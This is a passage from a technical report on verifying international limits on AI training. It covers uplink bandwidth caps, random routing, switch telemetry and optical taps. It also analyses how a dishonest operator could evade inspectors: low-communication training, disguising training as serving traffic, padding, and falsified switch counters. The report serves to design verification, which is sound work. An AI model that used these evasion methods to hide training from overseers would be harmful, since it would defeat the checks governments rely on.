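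They also checked this cap against an operator who splits one very deep model by layers across 128 pods. Even with hundredfold compression, the pods could train on only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta trained Llama.

Scher and Thiergart call their cap illustrative, and it is already too low for faster hardware. A fast 72-GPU node needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for serving, eleven times the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a cap of 1 megabyte per second after running a small experiment.

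### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from 2026, sets a much higher cap and adds other obstacles to training. Each pod is one rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, with just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model efficiently. A traffic shaper, a device that delays data above a set rate, holds the rack's uplink to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. It counts bytes without reading them, so the traffic can stay encrypted. If the operator and the inspector don't trust each other's shapers, each can install one, in series, and the stricter limit applies.

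Racks have no direct links to one another. Every request goes through a router that picks a rack at random from a group of at least 100. To search the web, the model writes a structured request into its answer. Software outside the rack runs the search and returns the result as a new request, which the router will probably send to a different rack. Cameras, locked enclosures and spot inspections guard against undeclared cables and radios.

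Nobody has built this system yet, and Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in it. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a research training program, describes the company as a builder of computing clusters whose operation outsiders can verify. An AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude Fable generated the appendix that contains the slowdown estimates. The appendix's formulas are simple enough to check by hand, and the main figures follow from them, but the assumptions are more debatable.

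Lucid Computing plans to test a traffic shaper and random routing on two servers with eight GPUs each, according to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A government-funded research institute will host the servers and run an independent red team, which will try to break the system. The 18-month project should show whether the shaper withstands attack, but sixteen GPUs are too few to test random routing among a hundred racks. The company says that nobody has solved how to scale to 100,000 accelerators and that the test system will not be "treaty-grade".

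### Where the 1 Gb/s comes from

Lucid Computing bases the cap on how much data a rack could move if it served users at full speed. Its example is a model with 6 trillion weights, Lucid's estimate of the size of Claude Fable. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights, here 400 billion, for each token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 6 of the 13.5 terabytes of memory on the rack's GPUs.

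Computing speed limits how fast the rack can read prompts. Each token takes two operations per active weight, or 8 × 10¹¹ in total, and the rack manages 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at half its peak speed:

3.6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (8 × 10¹¹) = 450,000 tokens per second.

At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 megabytes of text per second, or 5 to 6 after tripling it for encryption, formatting and retries. Images take more bytes per token, and prompts full of them could bring in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. The rack generates about 100,000 tokens per second, so outgoing traffic is only 1 or 2 megabytes per second.

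A cap of 1 Gb/s, or 125 megabytes per second, is at least twice the highest of these figures. That is 14 Mb/s per GPU, nearly 1,800 times what Scher and Thiergart would allow.

The allowance for formatting may be too small. If each token is sent in Cankaya's 250-byte wrapper, 100,000 tokens per second take up 25 megabytes per second, which is still under the cap. At 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, the wrapped answers would take up 180 megabytes per second and exceed it. An operator with a model that fast would have to add the wrapper outside the rack or put several tokens in each wrapper.

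### Training a model ten times larger

The appendix's next case is an operator who secretly trains a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the permitted one. Training takes more memory than serving because the GPUs must also store gradients and running statistics for every weight. At 8 bytes per weight, a low estimate, one copy of the model in training needs 480 terabytes. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, including the slower memory attached to its CPUs, so the copy must span at least 16 racks. Without a cap, each rack would contribute 12,000 tokens of training per second.

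The cap slows conventional training the most. In one common method, machines fetch the weights they need from one another at every step. Each rack would receive about 120 terabytes per step, which would take 11 days at the cap, while the computation takes nine seconds. The operator could instead leave the weights in place and exchange only gradients and intermediate results. The gradients alone would then take more than seven hours per step, making training about 2,900 times slower. Random routing makes both methods even slower. Lucid Computing gives a 1,000-fold slowdown as a conservative minimum for conventional training.

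DiLoCo reduces how often copies of a model synchronize, but it assumes fast links within each copy. Here a single copy spans 16 racks, which must exchange data over their capped uplinks at every step. The operator would have to arrange the racks as a pipeline, in which each rack holds a group of the model's layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next rack.

SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023) is designed for pipelines over slow connections. Each machine sends its results to any machine that holds the next stage. No machine needs a full copy of the model, but the capped uplinks are a bottleneck, as they are for DiLoCo, because the intermediate results for every token have to cross them.

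With 16 stages, those results cross 15 boundaries on the way forward, and gradients cross the same 15 on the way back. Each crossing carries 16,384 numbers of two bytes, or 32,768 bytes. To keep its GPUs fully busy, a rack would need

12,000 × 30 × 32,768 bytes ≈ 11.8 gigabytes per second,

which is 94 times the cap. Random routing multiplies this by about 16, because only one rack in 16 holds the right stage. Data that lands on any other rack is wasted, and it also uses up that rack's allowance. The slowdown factor is therefore about 1,500. If the operator can compress the intermediate results fourfold, the factor drops to about 370, which Lucid Computing rounds down to 350 for its claimed lower bound.

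The appendix gives the example of a training run that would normally need 69 million GPU-hours, or about three months on 32,000 GPUs. If the run needed 370 times as many GPU-hours, it would take an operator with 720,000 GPUs about four years.

### How firm the lower bound is

The slowdown factor is inversely proportional to the cap, so an agreement that allowed 10 Gb/s instead of 1 Gb/s would reduce it by nine-tenths. The factor also depends on compression and on who assigns racks to routers.

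| Assumptions | Factor at 100 Mb/s | Factor at 1 Gb/s | Factor at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 15,000 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Fourfold compression | 3,700 | 370 | 37 |
| Fourfold compression, and the operator assigns racks to routers | 250 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Hundredfold compression | 150 | 15 | 1.5 |

The hundredfold row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the same formula.

Random routing hinders training only if each router serves racks that hold different stages. An operator who controlled which racks each router serves could put racks with the same stage behind one router. The factor would then fall to about 25, and the same 720,000 GPUs would finish the example run in about 100 days. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that inspectors control the assignment of racks to routers and reshuffle it regularly. After a reshuffle, an operator would need 30 to 70 hours per rack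 to move the training data structures back into place over the capped links.

Compression is a bigger uncertainty. The appendix considers compression of up to eightfold and describes even that as unproven for training a frontier model from scratch. Researchers have gone much further with small models. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compressed intermediate results 100-fold and 128-fold in models with up to 8 billion weights, but this reduced the models' quality. In tests with 2 and 3.5 billion weights and at least eight stages, they typically gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability than uncompressed models did. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined such compression with infrequent synchronization in models with up to a billion weights, with a modest loss of quality.

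*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) describes training billion-weight models on long texts over links as slow as 300 Mb/s. The models learned as fast as they would have in a centralized cluster with 100 Gb/s links.

The hidden model in the appendix is 7,500 times larger than the largest of these, and compression may work less well at that size. But if hundredfold compression still worked, the factor would be 15, and 720,000 GPUs could finish the example run in two months. The cap would not slow an operator who also controlled the routing. So 350 is a lower bound only for the training methods that the appendix considers.

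Inspectors could lower the cap. Text prompts need only 5 or 6 megabytes per second, so a rack that handles only text prompts could work under a 100 Mb/s cap, which would raise every factor tenfold. Racks that process images would need a higher cap, and Scher and Thiergart suggest extra oversight for those.

### Why padding does not help

An operator can send dummy bytes across the border with almost no penalty, but under a cap, each one uses up allowance that the hidden run needs. If a rack spends half its allowance on fake answers, the hidden run gets only the other half, and its slowdown factor doubles from 370 to 740. Genuine answers have the same effect. Changing the timing doesn't help either, because the shaper limits the total for each minute.

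The operator has more to gain by arguing for a larger allowance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a procedure that lets operators negotiate a higher limit if they show that their serving needs it. Image prompts can need ten times as much bandwidth as text, so an operator could claim that its racks regularly process images when they rarely do. Inspectors would have to test such claims on real workloads.

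A hidden cable would bypass the cap, so the estimates in the appendix depend on physical inspections. Lucid Computing leaves a full analysis of physical security for later.

### Training that fits under the cap

The slowdown shrinks as the hidden model gets smaller. For a model only twice the size of the permitted one, with layers of the same width, the formula gives a slowdown of about 75 with fourfold compression. A model that fits in one rack can train there at full speed. This includes models the size of DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion weights would need 5.4 terabytes at 8 bytes each.

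Several racks could also train such a model together using DiLoCo. Each rack would hold a full copy of the model, so only the periodic updates would cross the uplinks. At one byte per weight, sending an update at the 1 Gb/s cap takes about 90 minutes, slightly longer than 500 ten-second training steps (83 minutes). If the racks keep computing during the transfer, synchronizing every 500 steps slows the run by less than 10%, while synchronizing every 100 steps slows it by a factor of about five. Random routing adds little, because every rack needs the same update.

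This arithmetic suggests that these runs could spread efficiently over many racks despite the cap and the router, contrary to what Lucid Computing says. The main doubt is whether such rare synchronization works at this size, since the largest public DiLoCo-style runs cited in the appendix have about 10 billion weights. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s, one such update would take two months.

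Fine-tuning with LoRA fits under the cap even more easily. If an operator trained added weights one-thousandth the size of the 6-trillion-weight model, an update would be 12 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and cross the uplink in about a minute and a half.

Reinforcement learning is hard to detect from network traffic alone, because most of its computing time goes into having the model attempt tasks, which produces traffic that looks like serving. If the model is small enough, the training step that follows can run inside one rack and produce no traffic outside it.

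Racks that generate attempts for reinforcement learning need new weights from time to time, and inspectors might notice the deliveries. A serving rack can keep the same model for weeks, so frequent bulk deliveries would be suspicious. The cap also limits how often an operator can deliver a full set of weights, but LoRA updates are small enough to fit easily under the cap.

Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with synthetic data, which is text that models generate to train other models. If generating that text takes up most of a training project's computing time, a cap would not restrict most of the project. Lucid Computing excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from its design and would handle them through recomputation in a later phase.

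### Loading models and serving under the rules

A compliant operator also has to exceed a strict cap whenever it loads a model. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest equipment that switches to full speed for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in 16 seconds. Loading needs only incoming traffic, so the equipment could lift the cap in that direction alone, and gradients would still have to leave the pod at the capped rate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either limiting total traffic over a longer period or first sending the weights to a server that the inspector trusts, which checks them and passes them on.

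Lucid Computing's cap is high enough to load a model without an exception, but loading the 6-trillion-weight model would take more than 13 hours. The example rack has 4 terabytes of fast storage, too little for a spare copy, so a restart could require loading the whole model again. The random router also can't deliver weights to a chosen rack, so the weights would need a separate path that inspectors control.

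Operators would also have to change their software, which Lucid Computing calls the most burdensome part of the design for model developers. Simple text generation needs few changes. Engineers who debug programs on a live machine, install packages as they go or read directly from a company database would have to move that work outside the racks. Code that agents run on the same machine as the model would have to move too.

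Random routing makes inference less efficient. Today an operator can send each turn of a conversation to the same machine, which still holds the KV cache from earlier turns. Under random routing, a different rack usually has to process the whole conversation again. If an agent makes 50 tool calls while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the racks process about 2.5 million tokens of input instead of 100,000. Random assignment can also overload a rack while others have spare capacity. Lucid Computing suggests letting a busy rack refuse new requests for about ten seconds, but inspectors would have to limit these pauses because an operator could use them to steer training data to particular racks.

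## Telemetry from leaf and spine switches: counters, sFlow and in-band telemetry

A cap on a pod's uplink limits training but doesn't show inspectors what the machines are doing. Records from the compute network's switches could show them which machines exchange data and when. Engineers already collect these records, called telemetry, to find faults and congestion. A switch can count the bytes on each port, sample individual packets, and measure how long packets wait inside it.

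### Three records from the same switch

Every switch port has interface counters that keep a running total of all the bytes and packets entering and leaving it. Monitoring systems typically read these counters every 30 or 60 seconds, according to Motadata, a vendor of monitoring software. The counters don't record addresses, and InMon, the company that developed sFlow, notes that they can show a spike in traffic but not what caused it.

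Reading a counter once a minute also hides bursts. Suppose a rack of 72 GPUs trains a copy of the 671-billion-weight model with a step every ten seconds. At each step, each GPU's link carries 1/72 of the 1.34 terabytes of gradients, or 18.6 gigabytes, in about 0.37 seconds. Over a minute, the counter rises by 112 gigabytes, an average of 15 Gb/s, or less than 4% of the link's capacity. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes this problem on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. The researchers' 60-second readings smoothed out the bursts, and they could not tie the leaf switches' byte counts to individual jobs.

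sFlow, a sampling method that many data center switches support, adds the addresses. The switch picks packets at random, on average one in every N, and sends the first 128 bytes of each to a collecting server, along with the ports where the packet entered and left. According to Nokia's *sFlow*, a manual page, the software on the switch forwards these samples immediately and leaves the analysis to the collector. Phaal and Panchen, in *Packet Sampling Basics*, explain that random selection keeps the sampling from falling into step with periodic traffic, which matters here because training is periodic.

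GPUs in different servers usually exchange data through RDMA, which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory directly. On Ethernet, each RDMA packet has a header with an operation code (such as read or write), the number of the connection at the receiving end and a sequence number. The headers in a plain packet total about 54 bytes, so a 128-byte sample also includes some 70 bytes of the data being transferred. An operator might insist that the switch remove that data from the sample. In a draft internet standard, *Export of RoCEv2 BTH Using IPFIX*, Lin and Zhang (2026) proposed adding the RDMA fields to IPFIX flow records, the format that border routers use. They warned that reading the extra header could slow the exporting device. The switch maker Arista already sells a version of this feature, which Hornsberger (2026) describes as a way to analyze traffic from AI workloads.

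The most detailed record comes from in-band telemetry, in which packets collect measurements as they cross the network. *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* (2020), with contributions from Alibaba, Cisco, Dell, Intel and others, describes the method. The sender's network card or the first switch adds an instruction to the packet header. Each switch on the route then adds its identity, the packet's arrival and departure times, and the length of the queue the packet encountered. The last device removes this data and sends it to a monitoring system. For a gradient packet going from one leaf switch through a spine switch to another leaf, the data might show that the packet waited 40 microseconds at the spine behind 2 megabytes of other traffic. The specification also allows switches to leave the packet unchanged and send their measurements directly to the monitoring system.

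Alibaba's HPCC system (2019) used this kind of telemetry to adjust how fast each server sends, and the IETF, the internet's main standards body, has its own standard with similar fields. A full 400-gigabit port carries about 12 million packets of 4,096 bytes per second, so recording 30 bytes of measurements for every packet would produce about 370 megabytes per second from one port. Switches therefore measure only the flows on a configured list. The specification leaves the units of time and the definition of queue length to each manufacturer, so inspectors would need that information for every model of switch.

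### How much a sample can prove

An inspector who takes *n* samples and finds that *c* of them belong to a certain flow would estimate the flow's share of packets as *p* = *c* ÷ *n*. By the usual formula for a random sample, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, and dividing by *p* expresses it as a share of the flow itself:

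1.96 × √((1 − *p*) ÷ *c*), which is at most 196 ÷ √*c* percent.

The error therefore depends on the number of samples from the flow and hardly at all on how busy the switch is. In Phaal and Panchen's example, nine samples leave an error of 65%.

Motadata suggests sampling one packet in 10,000 to 20,000 on a 100-gigabit link. Sampling one in 50,000 on a 400-gigabit link would produce a similar number of samples. If the port is full and its packets are 4,096 bytes long, the inspector receives

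(50 × 10⁹ ÷ 4,096) × 60 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 14,600 samples per minute,

and the error is 196 ÷ √14,600, or 1.6%. A flow of 1 megabyte per second, the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for a pod's uplink, produces only about 18 samples an hour, and the error is 47%. After a full day it would still be almost 10%.

But inspectors need far fewer samples to detect a flow than to measure it. If the agreement bars two groups of machines from exchanging any data, a single sampled packet between them is evidence of a violation. When an inspector expects *c* samples, the chance of getting none is about e⁻ᶜ. For the flow of 1 megabyte per second, that chance is 5% after ten minutes and less than one in 40 million after an hour.

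Low-communication training would still show up in the switches' samples. If an operator reduced the gradient traffic of the 72-GPU rack 10,000-fold, the rack would still send about 33,000 packets per step. The leaf switches would sample two of them every three steps, or about 236 an hour, enough for inspectors to measure the flow to within 13% and see which racks it connects. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the packets contained gradients.

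RDMA sequence numbers could make measurements of slow flows much more accurate. Each connection numbers its packets in order and restarts the count after about 16.8 million packets, or 69 gigabytes at 4,096 bytes per packet. At 1 megabyte per second, that takes 19 hours, so two samples taken an hour apart would show how many packets the connection sent in between, without the 47% error. This only works if the connection stays open and the operator has not tampered with the numbering on its network cards.

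Inspectors can also check the samples against the counters. IPng's *VPP with sFlow* (2025) explains that sFlow software reports the interface counters alongside the samples so that the collector has the true total. If the samples from a port imply 100 Gb/s but its counter shows 150 Gb/s, the switch may have excluded some traffic from sampling.

### Reconstructing training jobs from flow data

A training job repeats the same sequence of calculations and exchanges at every step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from a model with 145 billion weights, whose traffic switched on and off in a regular pattern as the GPUs alternated between computing and sending. In the training traffic that *HyGra* (2026) analyzes, switch queues grow and shrink in a similar cycle. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic as predictable even at a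 fine scale, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in aggregate but random in detail.

Cloud companies have used this regularity to find out what their customers' machines are doing. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a large training platform at Huawei, where customers rent GPUs and keep the details of their jobs private. The platform's switches copy traffic to a storage server, which yields a record of each flow's start time, duration, size, addresses and route. The study used these records and a map of which GPUs are in which server.

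Their software first groups GPUs that exchange data. A single job can show up as several groups because traffic between GPUs in the same server never reaches a switch, so the software merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. For each communicating pair of GPUs, it then uses changes in the gaps between flows to divide the traffic into training steps. It labels a pair as passing intermediate results between layers if all the pair's flows in a step have the same size, and as synchronizing gradients if the sizes vary. Finally, it corrects inconsistent labels using the rule that if A synchronizes with B and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group.

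The software found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the jobs with the teams that ran them. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled every pair correctly from one minute of data, compared with 96% without the correction step. The researchers also reconstructed when each step of another 1,024-GPU job began and ended, and their timeline differed from the job's own logs by less than 0.3%.

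Alibaba Cloud does something similar with more than 40,000 GPUs. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out which machines are training together from periodic bursts at their network cards, without access to the customers' models. It follows about 2,000 jobs at once with two ordinary servers. The system is designed to find broken connections. The paper reports that 98.2% of its alarms were real faults, but this does not measure how well it recognizes jobs. The repeating pattern is visible even at a single switch. In a test of *FlowPulse* (2025) on a network with 32 leaf switches, deviations from the pattern exposed one faulty link that corrupted 1.5% of its traffic.

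These results show that flow records and a map of the servers are enough to identify large training jobs when the operator behaves normally, but not that inspectors could catch an operator who wanted to hide one. Huawei's and Alibaba's platforms are for training, so neither study tested whether its method could tell training from serving. The customers also had no reason to disguise their traffic. The labels in the Huawei study depend on flow sizes, which padding can change. The grouping would be harder to defeat because it depends only on which GPUs communicate.

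Scher and Thiergart expect workloads to be difficult to classify when a state is trying to evade detection. They suggest that temporary access to the operator's code might help, because inspectors could then collect correctly labeled examples from the site. Inspectors could also test their methods on artificial traffic. *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads* (2025) introduces a tool that reproduces the bursts of a training job on programmable network hardware, so researchers don't need a full cluster.

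### What leaf switches see that spine switches miss

The wiring determines how much traffic turns around at a leaf and never reaches the spines. Most large clusters could connect all eight GPUs of a server to the same leaf. In the "rail-optimized" layout, engineers instead connect the first GPU of every server to the first leaf, the second to the second leaf, and so on. Each leaf and its attached GPUs form a rail. Eight leaves and their servers form a block that Juniper Networks calls a stripe, with up to 64 servers and 512 GPUs. Two GPUs on the same rail in one stripe can exchange data through one leaf. If GPU 4 in one server has data for GPU 5 in another, the first server can pass the data internally to its own GPU 5, which then sends it along rail 5. AMD's servers use this method by default.

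This layout suits gradient synchronization because each GPU can hold the same slice of the model as the GPUs in the same position in other servers, and only GPUs with the same slice need to combine gradients. A training job that fits in one stripe can therefore synchronize without sending anything over a spine. The SAKURAONE cluster has two such blocks, averaging 50 servers each. Konishi and colleagues describe training a 70-billion-weight model on 256 GPUs as a typical job, which would fit easily inside one block. A frontier run would need many stripes, and the spines would carry the exchanges between them. Lucid Computing's example of 69 million GPU-hours would take about 15 years on 512 GPUs.

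Even when gradients cross the spines, inspectors there can't easily tell how many GPUs are involved. According to *MonkeyTree* (2026), a gradient exchange sends one flow into each rack and one out, whether the job uses one server in the rack or all of them, so the spine traffic would be the same. The leaf has a separate port for each participating GPU, so its counters would show how many are taking part.

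Leaf switches also miss traffic inside a server or rack. On a machine with eight GPUs, that includes the exchanges within each group of eight, and in NVIDIA's GB200 design it includes everything that 72 GPUs send one another. A model that trains entirely inside one of these racks is invisible both to the leaf switches and to a device on the rack's uplink.

### Why serving is not quiet here

The 100,000-fold gap between training and serving counts only the tokens that enter and leave a pod. Serving can produce much more traffic than that on the compute network, from two sources.

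The first is the KV cache. Many operators now use separate servers for prefill, in which the model processes a prompt, and decode, in which it writes the answer. The prefill server has to send the KV cache to the decode server. For each token, the cache holds two sets of numbers per layer, so its size is

2 × layers × numbers per set × bytes per number × tokens.

*Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) applies this formula to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 1,024 numbers per set. At two bytes per number, a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces 1.3 gigabytes of cache. The text is about 16 kilobytes, so the transfer is about 80,000 times larger. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache and needs 0.27 gigabytes for the same prompt.

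*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports how fast servers with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs produce KV cache when they process prompts of 32,000 tokens. Two of the models it covers use full attention in every layer, so the cache in each layer grows with prompt length. The hybrid models limit that growth to a few layers.

| Traffic | Per 8 GPUs | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
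| KV cache, MiniMax-M2.5 (full attention) | 59.9 Gb/s | 7.5 Gb/s |
| KV cache, Qwen3-235B (full attention) | 33.4 Gb/s | 4.2 Gb/s |
| KV cache, Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | 8.3 Gb/s | 1.0 Gb/s |
| KV cache, MiMo-V2-Flash (hybrid) | 4.7 Gb/s | 0.6 Gb/s |
| KV cache, Ring-2.5-1T (hybrid) | 2.6 Gb/s | 0.3 Gb/s |
| Gradients, Llama 3.1 405B, from Scher and Thiergart's estimate | 66 Gb/s | 8.2 Gb/s |

A GPU that processes prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 sends almost as many bytes as a GPU that trained Llama 3.1 405B, while one that processes prompts for Ring-2.5-1T sends about 25 times fewer than the training GPU. Inspectors therefore have to know which model a site serves before they can judge whether its traffic is too high. Hybrid models produce less traffic per request, but operators may then send more requests over the same links.

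The bursts can also be similar in size and duration. In an example from *Lynx* (2026), the cache for a long prompt takes up 23.5 gigabytes and needs about half a second on a 400-gigabit link. The gradient burst from one GPU in the 671-billion-weight example is 18.6 gigabytes and takes 0.37 seconds. An inspector who saw only one of these bursts could not tell which it was.

KV-cache traffic may also start to cross the border. The Moonshot design sends caches from long prompts to another data center, and the researchers calculate that 512 prefill GPUs would need 170 Gb/s to do this for Ring-2.5-1T. That is far more than the 11 Gb/s that two sites would need to train a model together if they synchronized every 100 steps.

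The other heavy source is expert parallelism. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many sets of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. When the experts are on different GPUs, every layer has to send each token's intermediate results to the right GPUs and collect the answers. DeepSeek-V3's published design allows a rough estimate. It has 58 layers with experts, and each of them sends a token to eight experts as a list of 7,168 numbers. With one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, that comes to

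58 × 8 × 7,168 × 3 bytes ≈ 10 megabytes per token.

A DeepSeek server that generates 14,800 tokens per second would then exchange 148 gigabytes per second, or about 150 Gb/s for each of its eight GPUs. The real figure is somewhat lower, because some experts are in the same server, but still several times the 15 Gb/s of gradients in the 671-billion-weight example. A busy serving cluster on a network like this can therefore move more data than a training run.

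Newer hardware takes much of this traffic off the leaf switches. If all of a model's experts are in one rack of 72 GPUs, the traffic between them stays on the in-rack links. An agreement could require this placement at any site where inspectors rely on switch telemetry. The rule would be costly for operators with older eight-GPU servers, because a large model's experts don't fit in one server at an efficient batch size.

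### What cover would have to match

Because serving can generate this much traffic, a high byte count alone is weak evidence of undeclared work. Inspectors have to compare each record with the traffic the declared serving should produce, and how hard it is to disguise other work as serving depends on how precise that comparison is.

| Record | What cover has to match | Main cost to the operator |
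|---|---|---|
| Interface counters | Total bytes on each port | Spare bandwidth |
| sFlow | Which machines exchange data, in which direction and how much | Indirect routes, or a false declaration of the site's layout |
| In-band telemetry | Length and timing of bursts, and the queues they cause | Waiting accelerators |

An inspector can predict the KV-cache total fairly well. *ARK* (2026) notes that the size, destination and start time of each transfer are fixed once the prefill server has processed the prompt. The inspector can calculate the size from the prompt's length and the declared model, and a hashing gateway at the border could confirm the length. Cankaya's unit of 256 GPUs takes in about 442,000 tokens per second. At DeepSeek-V3's 66 kilobytes per token, the unit's prefill servers should send about 29 gigabytes per second.

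If 72 of those GPUs trained the 671-billion-weight model and synchronized at every step, they would send another 134 gigabytes per second, which the counters would show clearly. If they synchronized every 100 steps, they would add only 1.3 gigabytes per second, or less than 5% of the expected total. To notice that, inspectors would have to explain the site's traffic to within a few percent. They would have little chance of noticing if the experts were spread over many servers, because the unit's 26 decode servers could then exchange about 3,800 gigabytes per second, and even training that synchronized at every step would add less than 4%.

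An operator passing off training as inference would find it harder to explain which addresses exchange data. KV caches travel in one direction, from prefill servers to decode servers, and the pairs change as requests arrive. A model's experts exchange data in both directions, but only within the group of GPUs that holds one copy of the model. Training has to send gradients between copies, and two copies that serve different users have little reason to exchange data in both directions. If the operator declares which GPUs belong to each copy, inspectors can use sFlow to check the declaration within an hour, even for flows of 1 megabyte per second.

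To pass this check, an operator could declare several training copies as one large serving group. The inspector could then ask for evidence that the group runs a single copy, for example by comparing its traffic with what that layout should produce. The operator could also send gradients through other machines that are allowed to communicate. This would keep the suspicious pairs out of the samples, but each extra hop uses bandwidth and adds bytes to ports whose traffic the inspector has predicted. Neither method would use much accelerator time if the links have room. Operators also have legitimate reasons to move caches in both directions between prefill and decode servers, such as reusing the cache from an earlier turn of a conversation, so the declared rules would have to allow for that.

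Timing is the hardest thing to imitate without slowing the work, at least for ordinary training. An operator could spread the 0.37-second gradient burst over five seconds to make it look like steady traffic. If the GPUs wait for the exchange to finish, a ten-second step takes about 14.6 seconds, almost 1.5 times as long. If they start the next step in the meantime, they avoid most of the delay but work with slightly outdated weights. Liu and colleagues report that adding just 10 microseconds to the round trip between machines can slow training by about 20%, so fake bursts that fill the switch queues could slow the gradients they are meant to hide.

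Message size can also help distinguish training from serving. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), serving needs fast exchanges of small and medium-sized messages, while gradient synchronization moves large volumes. An operator could cut gradients into small messages, but a processor has to prepare each one in turn, which can take longer than sending the data. RDMA headers and in-band telemetry could help inspectors see the difference.

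Low-communication training avoids most of these drawbacks. If the copies synchronize every 100 steps, the operator can spread the exchange over more than 16 minutes, and a delay of several seconds hardly matters. Fine-grained timing then gives the inspector little advantage over counters and samples. Records of which machines communicate with each other remain useful because the copies still have to exchange data.

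Real serving can also hide training on the same GPUs. *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes BubbleTea, a system that fine-tunes a model in the short gaps when GPUs wait for one another during serving. In a test with four GPUs and real patterns of user requests, it processed 5 to 6 training examples per second. Response times at the 90th percentile were within 7% of those from serving alone, so most users would not have noticed. This was fine-tuning on a few GPUs, far from the scale of a frontier training run. But the answers would be genuine and would pass recomputation, and if the fine-tuning stayed inside a server, the switches would record only the serving traffic.

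### Who controls the switches

The operator configures all these records, and their designers assumed the operator would be honest. The INT specification describes the devices that add, collect and report measurements as "trusted" and assumes that one organization runs them. A dishonest operator could leave a flow off the measurement list, sample some ports less often, or install software that reports false counts. Encrypting the reports on their way to the inspector would not help, because the operator would falsify them before they were encrypted.

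Comparing devices would reveal some inconsistencies. The bytes a leaf sends to a spine should match the bytes the spine receives on that cable. The bytes that enter a leaf should also match those that leave it, apart from dropped packets and the switch's own messages. Counters on the servers' network cards could add another comparison. But an operator that controls every device can make all the false numbers agree, so these checks are much stronger if the inspector controls at least one device.

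Signed firmware would make some kinds of falsification harder, because a switch with this protection won't start software that lacks an approved signature. If the switch also has a security chip that reports a signed hash of the loaded software, inspectors can check remotely which version is running. Both sides would still have to agree on what that version does. The SAKURAONE cluster's switches run SONiC, an open-source operating system, so inspectors could read the same kind of code and compile it themselves. But the packet counts come from a proprietary Broadcom chip, which would be harder to examine.

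A signature on the software also doesn't cover the settings. An unmodified sFlow program will report very little if the operator sets it to sample one packet in a billion. The signed report would have to include the sampling rate, the list of measured flows and the address of the collector, and the inspector would need to know about every change to them.

It also doesn't reveal missing equipment. The INT specification describes a way to detect devices that don't take part in the measurement. Ordinary routing equipment lowers one counter in the packet header at each hop, while participating devices also lower a second one, so a difference between the two suggests that a packet has passed through a device that isn't participating. This method can't reveal a cable that bypasses the monitored switches, so inspectors would still have to compare the physical wiring with the declared layout.

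Inspectors could test the switches by connecting a machine to the network, sending a known number of bytes at unannounced times and checking that the counters, samples and queue measurements agree with what they sent. This would catch a switch that undercounts everything, but not one that falsifies only the flows between particular machines. Sending the test traffic from randomly chosen production servers would be more convincing, but would require the operator's cooperation.

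If the inspector supplied the switches, the operator could no longer alter their software or settings, but a rival government's equipment would carry all the traffic between the operator's GPUs. These switches could copy messages, slow the network or shut it down. Liu and colleagues note that a connection failure of more than four seconds can bring down an entire training job, and a serving cluster that spreads its experts over many machines also depends on a reliable network. Operators would probably want to inspect the switches and control their outgoing connections before accepting them.

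As a compromise, inspectors could supply only the spine switches. They could then check what the leaves send up to the spines, but not the traffic a leaf forwards between its own servers. In a rail-optimized cluster, the unchecked traffic includes the gradients of any job that fits in a 512-GPU stripe. To cover those jobs, inspectors would also need trustworthy equipment at the leaves or on the fibers between the leaves and the servers.

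## Optical taps on the spine and storage networks

Switch records come from equipment that the operator controls. Inspectors can get an independent record by diverting some of the light from the fibers that connect the switches. This copies the full contents of every message without involving a switch in the copying. But each tap leaves less light for a working link, and the links between pods carry far too much data to store. Cankaya therefore proposes tapping all of these links and recording a tiny random sample of the traffic.

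### How a splitter copies a link

Optical splitters, the fused-glass devices also used at the border gateway, usually send 10 to 50% of the light to the tap, according to *Designing for fiber TAPs*, a guide from the cabling company CommScope. Cankaya considers 5 or 10% for AI clusters. The data is encoded in changes in the light's brightness, so the copy is dimmer but still contains every bit.

A splitter needs no power or configuration, and its monitoring ports only send data out, as the monitoring company Gigamon explains. An inspector therefore can't use it to tamper with a training run. The splitter also adds no delay, which matters on a network where 10 extra microseconds can slow training by a fifth.

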